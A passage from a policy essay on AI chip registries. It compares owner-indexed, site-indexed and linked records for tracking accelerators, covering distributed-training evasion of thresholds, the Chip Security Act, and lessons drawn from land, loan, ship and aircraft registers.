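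Rahman estimates that the hardware would cost about $31 million for a run of 10^25 operations and $3.8 billion for 10^26, which is more than 120 times as much for ten times the computation. Because each site has little memory, the developer would also have to train too small a model for too long. By Rahman's estimate, the run of 10^26 operations would produce a model only as good as one from a well-planned run of 2.1 × 10^25 in a single cluster.

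These figures come from a simulation, and the largest are extrapolated well beyond published experiments. Rahman says the extrapolations mostly lean towards underestimating what an evader could achieve. Covenant-72B, a distributed training run published in 2026, compressed its communications almost ten times more than originally assumed in the simulation, with negligible loss of quality. The efficiency of scattered training is therefore more likely to rise than to fall.

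The objection is serious for a treaty that limits training, since a government or company that wanted to break the treaty would have a strong reason to scatter its chips. It matters much less for Malaysia's purposes, because the tenants who worried the minister used ordinary data centers, where a count at the entrance would have recorded their chips arriving and leaving. Energy planners can ignore it almost entirely, because a site with 16 H100s uses little more electricity than a few homes with their heating on.

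### Lower thresholds and linked sites

Governments could respond by registering smaller sites. Scher and Thiergart accept that governments might have to monitor even relatively small data centers if they expect well-resourced states to cheat. The draft treaty's threshold of 16 H100s is about a sixtieth of the one-megawatt threshold, which is roughly 1,000 H100s. But the sites in Rahman's scattered runs stay within the lower limit too. Rahman therefore recommends thresholds for memory, which TPP ignores, as well as for computing speed, because memory limits the size of the model a site can train.

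Each reduction also weakens the case for indexing by building. Sixteen H100s fit in two servers. A room with two servers needs no special grid connection and probably no planning permit, and a satellite could not pick it out. Many universities and ordinary companies would have to register, and inspectors could visit only a few of them. Officials would have to rely on sales records or informants to find those that had not registered. Rahman's own list of countermeasures includes chip tracking, forensic accounting and whistleblowing, none of which starts from a known location.

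The other reply is to count linked sites together, as the American rule on linked data centers does. This works well for large sites. Rahman cites a 2025 study by Sevilla and Troynikov of a network of 23 large data centers, joined by 4,800 kilometers of fiber-optic cable and drawing 10 gigawatts in total. The data centers average more than 400 megawatts each, so all 23 would appear in any site registry, and officials would only have to learn of the cables and add up the entries.

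Small sites that communicate over the ordinary internet have no such cable between them. Rahman warns that even if officials found one of these sites, they might be unable to prove that it belonged to a larger training run. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting how much data can flow in and out of a group of chips, so that they could still answer users' questions in text but could not take part efficiently in distributed training. Inspectors could check this limit on site without access to the operator's code. But Rahman's results, for connections of only 100 megabits per second, suggest that the limit would have to be very low, and it would not affect sites that inspectors had not found.

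Officials could also add up the chips at all of a company's sites, whether or not a network joins them. This would cover the earlier firm with 900 H100s at each of twenty sites. But to find those sites, officials would need to know which company is behind each one, even where a subsidiary signed the lease, and they would need reports from sites that are each below the threshold. The duty to register would then depend on the company's total, as it does in an index by owner.

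## The case for recording both and linking them

A government could require owners to declare the chips they hold and operators to declare the chips in their buildings. The registry would then record which owner's chips are in which building. Maintaining these links takes work, so supporters have to show that the links reveal more than two separate lists would.

### Two companies at two sites

Suppose Company A owns 10,000 H100s, with 6,000 at site X and 4,000 at site Y. Company B owns 3,000, all at X.

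| | Site X | Site Y | Owner ledger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 6,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 |
| Company B | 3,000 | 0 | 3,000 |
| Site ledger | 9,000 | 4,000 | 13,000 |

The last column is the owner ledger and the bottom row is the site ledger. Both add up to 13,000, but an official who has only these totals can't work out the four figures in the middle. If all of B's chips were at Y, for example, A would have 9,000 at X and 1,000 at Y, and every total would stay the same. From the two ledgers, the official can tell only that A has between 6,000 and 9,000 chips at X and that B has between 0 and 3,000 there.

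If the US government blacklisted B, as it did Megaspeed, officials would need to know which data center to contact. They couldn't find out from either ledger alone, because the owner ledger doesn't list locations and the site ledger doesn't list owners. With two sites they could ask both operators, but Malaysia has 55 data centers running. The same gap affects questions about groups of companies, such as how much of Johor's computing power belongs to firms with an American ultimate parent.

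The United States and Malaysia are each assembling one side of such a table. American exporters file monthly reports on what they ship and to whom, and Malaysia plans to ask operators what is in their data halls. The Malaysian trade minister has asked the United States for a list of importers, which would supply the side Malaysia lacks.

### Scher and Thiergart's registry

The chip registry in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* would give a central regulator both the owner and the location of each chip. Scher and Thiergart rate its feasibility as high, meaning that they know of no major technological obstacle, and estimate that governments could design and introduce it in less than a year. Their estimate assumes worldwide political will comparable to the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. They call their assumptions very optimistic and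 have low confidence in most of their ratings, which they made quickly. The rating is good evidence that a registry needs no new invention, but a poor guide to when governments would agree on one.

They also expect a difficult start because, as far as they know, nobody has tracked existing chips centrally. A registry could open a full entry for each new chip at the factory and add older chips as owners declare them or inspectors find them.

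The proposal requires "AI chip owners / data center operators" to register, which leaves open whether both must file. If one filing is enough, officials get both the owner and the location from a single party. If both must file, officials can compare the two filings. Scher and Thiergart do want outside confirmation, which they would get by sending inspectors to declared data centers. Monitors could also watch the entrances for chips arriving or leaving, a measure they think could be in place within two years.

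### A minimal data model

A registry that links owners and locations needs at least three tables.

| Table | One entry for each | Main fields |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Accelerator | Serial number, model, TPP, dates of manufacture and destruction |
| Parties | Company or other legal person | Registered name and number, country, ultimate parent |
| Sites | Building or campus | Address, country, company that runs the building |

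The registry records who owns a chip and where it is in links between these tables, not in the tables themselves. A title link connects a chip to its owner, an operation link connects it to its operator, and a placement link connects it to a site. Every link has a start date, an end date if it has ended, and the name of whoever reported it.

The H100 that Firm A sold to Firm B in March, and that Firm B moved from Johor to São Paulo in September, would have these title and placement links:

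| Link | Start | End | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title: Firm A | Original purchase | March | Firm A and Firm B |
| Title: Firm B | March | | Firm A and Firm B |
| Placement: Johor | Installation | September | Operator of the Johor site |
| Placement: São Paulo | September | | Operator of the São Paulo site |

The sale changes only the title links and the move changes only the placement links. The linked registry records both events with their dates, whereas neither index on its own caught both. After the chip has left Malaysia, an official can still find that it belonged to Firm B and was in Johor on 1 June, because clerks close old links and never overwrite them.

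Keeping parties in their own table saves work when companies change hands. If another firm buys Firm B, the registry records the new ultimate parent and the date in one entry, and the links to Firm B's chips stay as they are. The same applies when a new company takes over running a building.

Recording who reported a chip's location matters as much as recording the dates. If a tenant and a landlord disagree about where a chip is, the registry can hold two placement links for it, each with its own source, until someone settles the question. A database with a single location field would keep only the latest report. Clusters would need a fourth table.

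### Finding 500 missing chips

Suppose 500 of Company A's chips now leave site Y and A doesn't report it. A's declaration still lists 10,000 chips. An independent company runs the building and counts the servers every month, so its next report lists 3,500 chips. The site ledger falls to 12,500, which is 500 short of the owner ledger. The placement links narrow the search to A, the only company with chips at Y.

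If A runs the building itself, it can report 4,000 chips. Both ledgers still total 13,000, so officials have no reason to suspect anything. The second ledger exposes the loss only if someone other than A counts the chips at Y.

The same loss at X would be harder to trace. The operator would count 8,500 chips and report a shortfall of 500, which could belong to A or to B. To tell which, the operator would have to count each tenant's equipment separately or record serial numbers. Serial numbers also guard against substitution. If A replaced 500 working chips at Y with broken ones, every count would still be correct, but the serial numbers would no longer match. Scher and Thiergart warn that basic serial numbers won't withstand a determined adversary, since a company could move a label from one chip to another. They suggest a secret key or a physical fingerprint inside the chip, but are unsure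 how well today's chips would resist tampering.

Some discrepancies are innocent. A chip on a truck belongs to someone but is in no data center, so the ledgers can agree only if the registry accounts for it:

chips owned = chips at sites + chips in transit + chips in storage

If A had announced that the 500 chips were on their way to a new site, the sum would be 12,500 + 500 + 0 = 13,000. The "in transit" label could also hide stolen chips, so each shipment needs an expected arrival date. If no site has reported the chips by that date, officials can treat them as missing.

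Two reports also help officials catch honest mistakes. Suppose an owner and a site operator each fail to report one move in ten, independently of each other. Officials would miss 10% of moves if only one party reported, but only the 1% that neither reports if both did. In another 18% of cases, officials would receive one report without the other and could ask why. This advantage disappears when one company prepares both reports, since whatever it forgets or hides will be missing from both.

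### Cluster reports under Executive Order 14110

The United States came close to collecting owner and location together for its largest clusters. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, called for anyone who acquired or possessed a large computing cluster to report its location and total computing power. Because acquiring or possessing a cluster triggered the duty to report, the resulting records would have been indexed by owner, with location as a field.

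Under the order's interim definition, however, machines counted as one cluster only if they were in the same data center. The threshold was about 100,000 H100s, so a company that owned 120,000, split evenly between two data centers, would not have had to report either cluster, even if a fast connection joined them. The registry would have totaled each owner's chips at each site, but never across sites.

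Commerce's export bureau proposed its rule for quarterly reports in September 2024 but had not issued a final version when President Trump revoked the order. Under the rule, the company with the cluster would have supplied both its name and the location, so officials would have had no second report to compare with the first. Chips that left the day after a filing could also have stayed on the list for three months.

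Energy law may now provide a record of American data center sites. In December 2026 the House passed a bill on permits for energy projects and sent it to the president. According to Mint's *What's in the Landmark Permitting Bill Heading to Trump's Desk*, the bill requires data centers to report their energy use to the Energy Information Administration, the government's energy statistics office. These reports could help officials check a list of sites, but they would not identify the owners of the chips inside.

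### The Chip Security Act

The U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act*, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would have let the Secretary of Commerce keep a record of both the location and the current end user of each exported chip. It would also have let the Secretary check who owned a chip and where it was, and required license holders to supply the information. Advanced chips would have needed some means of location verification before export.

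The Secretary "may" keep this record, so Commerce could carry out the rest of the law without creating one. The record would only have to show the end user, even though the Secretary could verify ownership. If Company B rented its 3,000 chips at X to Company C, the record could list C at X and leave out B. Commerce could add the owner, because the clause only sets a minimum.

Representative Bill Huizenga of Michigan offered a longer version in June 2026, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It keeps the powers to verify and record almost word for word but changes much of the surrounding text.

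| | May 2025 bill | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Verifying ownership and location | Optional | Optional |
| Record of location and end user | Optional | Optional |
| Who can be required to supply data for it | Holders of export licenses and other authorizations | Anyone involved in design, manufacture, sale, distribution, export, licensed transfer, oversight or physical security |
| What the security mechanism must verify | The chip's location | Whether the chip has been illegally diverted to a "destination of concern" |
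| Deadline for the first requirements | 180 days | One year |
| Reports of suspected diversion | Required | The final rule may require them |

The amendment's wider list of people who must supply data is a clear improvement for anyone who wants a linked record. Commerce could ask both the seller and the firm that guards the building for an account of the chips and compare the two, whereas the original text would have let it ask only the company with the license.

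The change in what mechanisms must verify, however, could leave Commerce without a chip's location. A mechanism would be enough if it could rule out every destination of concern, meaning any country that is under an American arms embargo or that the Secretary names, even if it could not show whether a chip was in Johor or São Paulo. Commerce would then have to get the site from someone's report. The amendment also would not direct Commerce to apply any of its requirements to chips inside the United States, so the record could omit a large share of the world's accelerators.

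The amendment accepts several kinds of mechanism, including a periodic audit or inventory at the approved destination, or a periodic statement from a company headquartered in the United States, or from its subsidiary, that all its chips are accounted for. The company must certify that it has continuous control over the chips, including their operation, repair and disposal. Under the June text, audits or companies' own statements could be enough, though news reports have sometimes made the bill sound stricter. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, for example, describes it as requiring chipmakers to track the location of their processors.

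The House Foreign Affairs Committee had passed another version in March 2026. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that the record was optional there too and argues that Congress should make it mandatory, because the record would help with enforcement now and could help verify a treaty later. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, also objects that the bill calls for "periodic" rather than random audits, which would give a company time to move chips before the auditors arrive. The committee's text still required the final rule to include reports whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not been diverted, but by June those reports had become optional as well.

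Congress has tried to pass the bill as part of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense bill. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) reported in July that the Senate's version was likely to include it. By November it did, according to *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (The Korea Times). The Trump administration had not endorsed it at that point.

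On 4 December 2026 Bloomberg's Maggie Eastland reported that House and Senate leaders had agreed to put the bill in the final defense package. The day before, Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, had given the last approval needed. Her anonymous sources said that the bill had changed very little and that the full text could appear within days. Both chambers still had to pass the package.

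Nobody could therefore confirm on 4 December that the record-keeping clause had survived. It probably had, because it was in the bill of May 2025, the committee's text of March 2026 and the June amendment, and lobbyists are unlikely to fight at the last minute against a power that Commerce may leave unused. It is harder to guess whether the final text has the short or the long list of people who must supply data, and the choice of list will decide how easily Commerce could obtain a second report.

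### More upkeep and more conflicts

A linked registry has to process both sales and moves, whereas a registry with one index can ignore one or the other. An ordinary database can still hold all the entries. With three links for each chip, the 13,000 chips in the example need 39,000 links, and ten million chips would need 30 million. A company that sells 3,000 chips can report them all in one file.

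Matching names takes more effort. An owner might register as "B Holdings" while a landlord's lease is with "B Cloud Malaysia". Unless both records use the same company number, the registry won't connect B's title to B's machines. The regulator has to issue identifiers for parties and sites before the first reports arrive, and somebody has to correct them when companies merge or buildings expand.

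Comparing two ledgers also produces false alarms. Suppose clerks mistype one serial number in 200. With 13,000 chips, each ledger would have about 65 errors, and about 130 chips would fail to match. A theft of 20 chips would be easy to overlook among them. Software can sort out many of these cases, because a typing error usually leaves two unmatched numbers, one in each ledger, that differ by a digit or so, while a missing chip leaves one in the owner ledger only. In the first years, however, many older chips will be in one ledger and not yet in the other, and officials will have trouble telling a late registration from a loss.

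Officials still need to know whom to hold responsible while a conflict between records is unresolved. If A says it sold 500 chips to B in June and B denies receiving them, a registry could hold A responsible until B confirms. If an owner and a site operator disagree about how many chips are at a site, the registry could use the operator's count in its totals and give the owner a fixed time to explain the difference. Any such rule will sometimes be wrong, and companies may try to exploit it. For instance, a landlord in a rent dispute could report a tenant's chips as missing.

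Linking owner and location records exposes errors that would go unnoticed in a single list. When the two records conflict, officials have a serial number, two companies to question and a building to visit. These visible conflicts would make a linked registry look less reliable than a single list, even though the single list contains the same errors.

### When one company files both reports

The more serious objection is that the two reports may not be independent. Five companies control about two-thirds of the world's AI computing power, and where one of them both owns the chips and runs the building, it would file both the owner's report and the operator's. The matching records would look like confirmation even though one company supplied both, and officials might inspect less often than they would with a single list they knew to be unchecked.

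The same can happen with tenants. A landlord who rents out space may never open a customer's servers and might fill in the form by copying the customer's inventory. A cloud company and the firm that runs its data center may also share a parent company. Under the June amendment, Commerce could accept statements from American companies where they have full control of their chips, which is where a second party is least likely to be counting the chips.

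This weakness matters less for export control than one might infer from the two-thirds figure. The large American companies have much to lose from a false report, and the Malaysian minister complained about tenants, whose landlord is a separate company that can count the chips they bring in. The weakness matters more for a treaty that limits training, because the companies and governments with the most chips would be the ones under inspection, and a government might help its own companies falsify both reports.

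The data model can at least show which placements lack confirmation. The parties table lists each company's ultimate parent, so software can check whether a chip's owner and the company that runs the building belong to the same group. If they do, the registry can mark the placement as unconfirmed. In the example, if A runs site Y and an independent company runs X, the registry would mark 4,000 of the 13,000 chips.

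A third party can then supply the missing report. Electricity meters would expose only large discrepancies, but the chip vendor is another possible source. According to Eastland, Nvidia announced at the end of November 2026 that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to run software that can track its chips for American audits.

Inspectors can also go to the unconfirmed chips first. Suppose 500 of A's chips are missing from Y and A has hidden the loss. If inspectors choose at random from all 10,000 chips on A's list, one in 20 is missing, and they must ask to see 59 to have a 95% chance of discovering the loss. If they choose only from the 4,000 at Y, one in eight is missing and 23 are enough. Inspectors with only an owner ledger would not know to go to Y, and those with only a site ledger would have no list of A's serial numbers to choose from.

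## What land, loan, ship and aircraft registries show

The arguments so far have mostly relied on invented companies. Registers of land, loans, ships and aircraft are much older than accelerators, and there are real cases of people who searched a single index in them and missed something.

### Land: sellers, buyers and parcels

When people buy land in the United States, they usually take the deed to a county recorder, who keeps a copy and indexes it, in most counties by name. The grantor index lists sellers alphabetically, the grantee index lists buyers, and each entry gives the volume and page of the full deed. To check who owns a plot, a searcher looks up the present owner in the grantee index to find the previous owner, then repeats this for each earlier owner. The searcher then looks up each of those owners in the grantor index, in case one of them also sold or mortgaged the land to somebody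 else.

A tract index has a page for each piece of land and lists every deed that affects it, regardless of who signed the deed. Only a few states, including Nebraska and Utah, require recorders to keep one. Keeping a tract index takes more work because a clerk has to read each deed and decide which land it covers.

Some failures of name indexes are clerical. Older index books may be handwritten and often sort names only by their first letter, according to the Texas Real Estate Research Center. The American Surveyor's *Record Title* (2012) describes misspellings as more common than entries out of order. But a searcher using a name index can also miss a deed that the clerk entered correctly, as in the Minnesota Supreme Court's *Board of Education v. Hughes* (1912), which concerned a vacant lot in Minneapolis that Carrie Hoerger sold twice, for $25 each time.

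| Deed | Signed | Recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Hoerger to L. A. Hughes | May 1906 | 16 December 1910 |
| Hoerger to Duryea & Wilson, real estate dealers | April 1909 | 21 December 1910 |
| Duryea & Wilson to the Board of Education | November 1909 | 27 January 1910 |

Hoerger had left the buyer's name blank on the first deed, and Hughes filled in his own only shortly before recording it. The court dated his purchase from then, which made him the later buyer. Minnesota protected a later buyer who paid for land without knowing of an earlier sale, provided that he recorded his deed first. The Board had recorded its deed almost eleven months before Hughes, but the court ruled that this did not count. Anyone who looked up Hoerger on 16 December 1910 would have found no sale of the lot, and so would have had no reason to look up Duryea & Wilson. Their own deed was recorded five days after Hughes's,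 and the court concluded that Hughes owned the lot.

A tract index would have listed the Board's deed on the lot's page from January onward. Reppy (2010) says in *Some Issues Raised by Alaska's Recording Act* that a searcher would readily find such a deed in a true tract index. Some courts expect buyers to consult a tract index where the recorder keeps one, and Reppy's examples include a 1989 Minnesota decision.

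An owner index for chips could fail at the same point. Suppose a manufacturer sells 1,000 chips to a reseller and neither reports the sale. The reseller then sells them to Firm A, and both report that sale. The chips now appear in both the manufacturer's entry and Firm A's, but an official reading the manufacturer's entry has no reason to check Firm A's. If both entries list serial numbers, software can find the duplicates immediately.

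### What a parcel search misses

Computers have made these searches much easier, but a search can still miss a deed. Alaska's land records are online, and Reppy examined what a search by description would find. If an owner buys a large plot under its government survey number and then sells part of it under a description that measures the boundaries from a road junction, a search for the survey number won't find the second deed, although both deeds are in the database. A tract index would show it, because a clerk would already have worked out that the two descriptions overlap. Officials searching a compute registry will have the same difficulty if one operator enters a site's street address and another enters the name of its campus.

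Searching by parcel can also miss records. In another of Reppy's examples, an owner of two adjoining lots sells lot 2 with a right of way over "contiguous land" that he is keeping. That land is lot 1, but the deed doesn't identify it as lot 1. A later search for lot 1 therefore misses the right of way, while a search under the owner's name finds the deed.

Title insurers must compensate buyers whose title proves defective, so they use both name indexes and tract indexes, which sort records by parcel. In 1970 an Alaskan named Lowery sold a plot that he was still waiting to receive from the federal government. He received it in August 1973 and sold it again in October to a couple named Sabo. The Alaska Supreme Court protected the Sabos because it did not expect buyers to search for sales made before the seller owned the land. Reppy points out that the first sale was on the same page of the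 name index, thirteen lines above the first entry the Sabos had to read. The private tract indexes that Alaska's title insurers keep would also have revealed it. Title insurers across the country have spent heavily on re-sorting public name records by parcel, which is good evidence that a name index alone is not enough.

Land tract indexes are weaker evidence for indexing chips by location than for indexing them by serial number. Land does not move, so a parcel's location identifies it, and a tract index files deeds by both object and place. For chips, those would be two separate indexes. A serial number is the closer equivalent of a parcel number, since a registry that listed chips by site would lose track of an H100 as soon as someone moved it without reporting the move.

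A compute registry also cannot easily copy how land registers get their information. Recording a deed is usually optional, but a buyer can lose the land if a deed is missing from the record. The Board recorded its own deed and still lost the lot, because Duryea & Wilson had not recorded theirs in time. Most buyers therefore record promptly without an inspector making them. A company that doesn't register its chips still keeps them, so the OHGOOD proposal tries to create a similar incentive with a refundable deposit.

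### Why lenders chose the debtor's name

A lender that accepts machinery as security needs to warn other lenders about its claim, or the borrower could pledge the same machines twice. American lenders do this by filing a short public notice called a financing statement under Article 9 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law the states have adopted. Filing usually "perfects" the claim, which means it holds against other creditors and in bankruptcy. The filing office indexes the notice under the debtor's name.

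Before a revision that took effect in 2001, a lender generally had to file a claim on ordinary goods in the state where the goods were. Under the revision, lenders file where the debtor is located for most types of property. Official comments on the change, printed in the Maine Legislature's *An Act to Adopt the Model Revised Article 9 Secured Transactions*, give several reasons. Debtors presumably move less often than their goods, so fewer filings end up in the wrong state. Lenders have fewer offices in which to file and search, and courts no longer have to decide whether particular goods are "mobile" or "ordinary".

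A corporation or limited liability company now counts as located in the state where it is registered, wherever its offices and machines are. Suppose a Delaware company has servers in ten states. Under the old rule, a lender would have had to file in all ten, and the next lender would have had to search in all ten. Now the first files and the second searches only in Delaware, and if the company moves servers to an eleventh state, the first lender doesn't have to file again. The American Bankruptcy Institute's *New Filing Rules Follow the Debtor* predicted that the change would make multistate lending much cheaper and simpler. The change also replaced the old test of a company's location, which FindLaw's *Revised Article 9 of the Uniform Commercial Code* calls "subjective and elusive".

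Among these older systems, Article 9 provides the best evidence for indexing by owner. Its drafters had long experience of filing by place and gave it up partly because goods move, as chips do. But the system serves lenders, who start with the name of a company that wants to borrow and care little where its machines are as long as it repays the loan. A customs officer who finds an unexplained crate of H100s has the chips but no name to search for.

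Article 9 still uses the law of the place where the goods are located to decide priority, meaning which lender gets paid first. In an example from the official comments, an English debtor has goods in England, and English law decides priority even if the debtor counts as located elsewhere. According to the Maine Legislature, Article 9 treats a foreign company as located in the District of Columbia if its home country has no general system of public filing, so a debtor may count as located there without ever having had an office there.

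### Names that do not match

A debtor index depends on accurate names. If a lender files under the wrong name, the notice is generally ineffective unless a search for the correct name, using the filing office's standard software, would still find it. A lender that types "B Holding" instead of "B Holdings" may therefore lose priority to another lender, or lose its security if B goes bankrupt, even if everyone involved knows which company the lender meant.

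Legislators found even a debtor's correct name hard to define. Nine years after the revision took effect, the *2010 Amendments* offered states two approaches to individuals' names. States could accept only the name on a driver's license or another specified document, or they could treat that name as sufficient but allow others, according to *Proposed 2010 Amendments to UCC RA 9* (2015). A company's name is easier because lenders can copy it from the document that created the company. When a debtor moves to another state, the old filing protects the lender for only four months unless the lender files in the new state.

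The index has another gap, similar to the one in the Minneapolis case. Suppose Firm A pledges 500 accelerators to a bank and then sells them to Firm B without telling the bank. The bank's claim usually survives the sale, but its notice is still filed under Firm A's name. A second bank that searches under Firm B's name finds nothing, and has to ask where the chips came from to discover the first claim.

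Searchers also get little information when they find a notice. *Part V Perfecting an Article 9 Security Interest*, from CALI, a publisher of law school teaching materials, calls a notice's contents "rather skimpy" compared with land records. A notice indicates that certain property of the debtor may be subject to a claim, and the searcher must ask the parties for details. It need not give a serial number, quantity or address.

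### Loans secured on accelerators

Accelerators are already entering this system as collateral. In March 2026 CoreWeave, an American company that rents out computing power, raised $8.5 billion against its chips and a customer contract. CoreWeave called it the largest chip-backed loan of its kind, according to Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Raises $8.5 Billion GPU Loan Backed by Meta Deal* (2026).

A loan of $3.1 billion followed in May, partly to buy GPU servers. CoreWeave's *Credit Agreement* (2026) gives the lenders a first claim on substantially all the assets of the borrower and the subsidiaries that guarantee the loan. It requires financing statements under the Uniform Commercial Code or its Canadian equivalent wherever the lenders need them to perfect that claim. The borrower, CoreWeave Financing DDTL V, LLC, is a Delaware company, so a financing statement against it belongs in Delaware under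 that name, even if every server is in another state.

The lenders still wanted to know where the equipment would be. The agreement's funding conditions require that title to the equipment has passed to the borrower's group, with an exception for certain tax arrangements. The equipment must also have arrived at or near a named data center site, and the halls where it will run must have power. CoreWeave redacted the names of all four sites in the public copy. The contract therefore links owner and location, as a linked registry would, but the public can see only the owner.

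Government officials could cheaply check an owner registry against financing statements. If a company had pledged accelerators to a bank but declared none, they could ask why. But the statements would not show how many chips to expect, and there would be no statement for a company that bought its chips with cash.

Officials would also need to know which names to search for. In August 2026 CoreWeave took out another loan through CoreWeave Financing DDTL V-V, LLC, whose name differs from the May borrower's by one letter and a hyphen. A 2025 CoreWeave loan was secured by the assets of CoreWeave Compute Acquisition Co. VII, LLC. A search for any one of these companies would miss claims against the other two. A compute registry that recorded each holder's ultimate parent could link them, which Article 9 does not do.

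### Ships: one number for life

A ship has the nationality of the country where it is registered, and the law of the sea allows it to sail under only one flag at a time. Open registries accept ships whose owners are based elsewhere, and three of the largest are those of Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands. A tanker registered in Liberia may belong to a Greek company and never visit Liberia, so its flag is a poor guide to both its owner and its position. If its next owner changes its name and flag, a search for the old name in Liberia's current register will no longer find it.

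The International Maritime Organization, a United Nations agency, introduced a permanent seven-digit number for each ship in 1987 and made it compulsory for larger merchant ships in 1996. The IMO number stays with the hull through every change of name, owner and flag until the ship is scrapped. A port inspector can use it to connect a ship's record under one flag with its record under another. Since 2009 each ship's registered owner and managing company have needed permanent numbers too, so officials can find a company's ships without relying on how its name is spelled.

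The last digit of a ship's number is a check on the other six. To test the number 9074729, software multiplies the first six digits by 7, 6, 5, 4, 3 and 2 and adds the results:

9×7 + 0×6 + 7×5 + 4×4 + 7×3 + 2×2 = 139

The sum ends in 9, which matches the last digit, so the number is valid. The test catches every swap of two neighboring digits and most single wrong digits. A compute registry could use a similar test to catch most mistyped serial numbers as clerks enter them.

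A permanent number does not identify who controls a ship, since the registered owner may be a shell company. Ships can also use false numbers. Some tankers that evade oil sanctions have broadcast the numbers of ships scrapped years earlier, much as someone could move a label from a dead chip to a working one.

### Aircraft: one register at a time

A similar rule applies to aircraft. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, an aircraft has the nationality of the country where it is registered, and it cannot be validly registered in two countries at once. An owner can move it to another country's register, but the new registration is valid only after the old country cancels its entry. If countries adopted this rule for chips, Singapore and America could not both count the H100 that moved from Singapore's register to America's, but they would still have to agree on which of them should register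 it.

An aircraft gets a new registration mark when it moves to another country's register, but it keeps its manufacturer's serial number. The Cape Town Convention of 2001 and its aircraft protocol created an international registry of financial claims on aircraft, which opened in 2006. Anyone can search it by manufacturer, model and serial number. If an airline pledges an airliner in one country and sells it to a company in another, the next lender can find the first claim without knowing that the airline ever owned it, which Article 9's debtor index does not allow.

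Lenders use a name index for most goods because it works for anything, including grain and office furniture, which have no serial numbers. They use a serial number index for airliners because each one has a permanent number, constantly crosses borders and is valuable enough to justify its own file. Accelerators also have serial numbers and cross borders, but there are millions of them and each costs tens of thousands of dollars, so the cost of each file matters more.

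The Cape Town system gives larger engines their own entries because airlines routinely move engines between aircraft. A claim recorded only against the airframe would not reliably show where the engine had gone. Chips can also be moved between servers, so a compute registry would do better with an entry for each chip than with one for each server.

### How a third of the American aircraft register went wrong

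In 2010 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimated that about a third of its 357,000 aircraft records were inaccurate. The law required owners to report a sale, a death, a scrapped aircraft or a change of address, but many had not done so. Police investigating drug smuggling, and rescuers looking for the owner of an overdue aircraft, could find in the register the name of someone who had sold the aircraft years before.

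The FAA required a report from every aircraft owner each year from 1970 to early 1978. From 1980, it asked for one when three years had passed without certain registration activity. Many forms were undeliverable or never returned. The FAA could not deal effectively with the missing forms, so it eventually told owners that they need not reply if nothing had changed. After that, it could not tell from a missing reply whether an owner had kept the aircraft, sold it or died.

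Penalties did not help much. The FAA could revoke the registration of an owner who failed to reply, but many of its revocation orders came back as undeliverable. According to the FAA's *Re-Registration and Renewal of Aircraft Registration* (2010), the agency kept the old entries because a new owner might still be flying the aircraft. If it had released the registration number for reuse, two aircraft might have flown with the same one.

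Some airlines, leasing companies and other commenters wanted the FAA to enforce the existing reports with fines or cancellation. The FAA replied that it already had those powers. It instead made every registration expire, over a period of three years, unless the owner registered again, with further renewals every three years. An owner's silence would now end the registration. The FAA compared this with longer intervals:

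| Renewal interval | Estimated error rate | Inaccurate records | Cost over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (existing system) | 36.5% | 132,100 | $8.4 million |
| Seven years | 21.7% | 68,900 | $7.5 million |
| Five years | 12.5% | 37,600 | $13.8 million |
| Three years | 5.7% | 18,800 | $29.9 million |

The last three error rates are projections. They also include mistakes as minor as an old address, so an error rate of 36.5% does not mean that the FAA had lost track of 132,100 aircraft. By these projections, correcting each record costs more as the interval gets shorter. Shortening it from seven years to five would cost about $200 over 20 years for each record corrected, and going from five years to three would cost about $860. In 2023 the FAA lengthened the interval to seven years, for which it had once projected an error rate of 21.7%.

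A compute registry with an error rate of 5.7% would have 57,000 doubtful entries for every million chips. Officials might mistake 1,000 diverted chips for a few more unreported sales or scrapped servers. Accelerators become obsolete much sooner than aircraft, so a three-year renewal interval would cover a large part of their working lives. Annual renewal would suit them better, particularly if each company could confirm its whole list in one file.

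But expiry might work less well for chips. An aircraft cannot legally fly without a valid registration, and airport staff can see its number, whereas an H100 runs just as well after its registration has expired. A government would have to attach a consequence to a missed renewal, such as a fine, an inspection or a ban on buying more chips. OHGOOD's deposit could be a mild consequence of this kind, because the owner would have to claim the repayment each year.

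### What permanent numbers repaired

The failures in these registers fall into a pattern.

| Index | What a search could miss | What would find it |
|---|---|---|
| Land, by seller and buyer | A deed that follows an unrecorded sale | An index by parcel |
| Loans, by debtor | A claim against a previous owner, or under a misspelled name | For aircraft, a search by serial number |
| Ships, by flag and name | The same ship under a new flag and name | The IMO number |
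| American aircraft, by registration number | A sale or scrapping that nobody reported | Expiry and renewal |

In the first three rows, a register already held the information, but the searcher had the wrong name or the wrong country. Indexing by a permanent number, or by a land parcel, which doesn't move, solves that problem well. A permanent number would also work well for chips that pass through several companies and countries, whether the registry is otherwise indexed by owner or by location.

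The aircraft register had a different problem. The FAA had every aircraft's serial number, but a third of its records were inaccurate because nobody had reported changes to the agency. Officials can use a serial number to match two reports about the same chip, but it doesn't help if nobody reports a change. To learn of the change, they need either a deadline that the holder can't ignore or a report from someone else.

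Ships and aircraft are easier to identify than accelerators because they regularly pass through ports and airports, where people who don't work for the owner can read their identifying numbers from the outside. An accelerator can stay inside a server in a locked hall for its whole working life, so an outsider can read its number only if the operator allows the server to be opened or if software reports the number remotely.

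## What weapons, nuclear, emissions and banking records show

Nuclear material and missiles are also usually kept in locked facilities. Governments that wanted to count each other's stocks had to agree on what each would report and when foreign inspectors could check. A government can order its own banks, hospitals and factories to report, but there are far too many of them to inspect closely.

### Nuclear material: accounts kept by place

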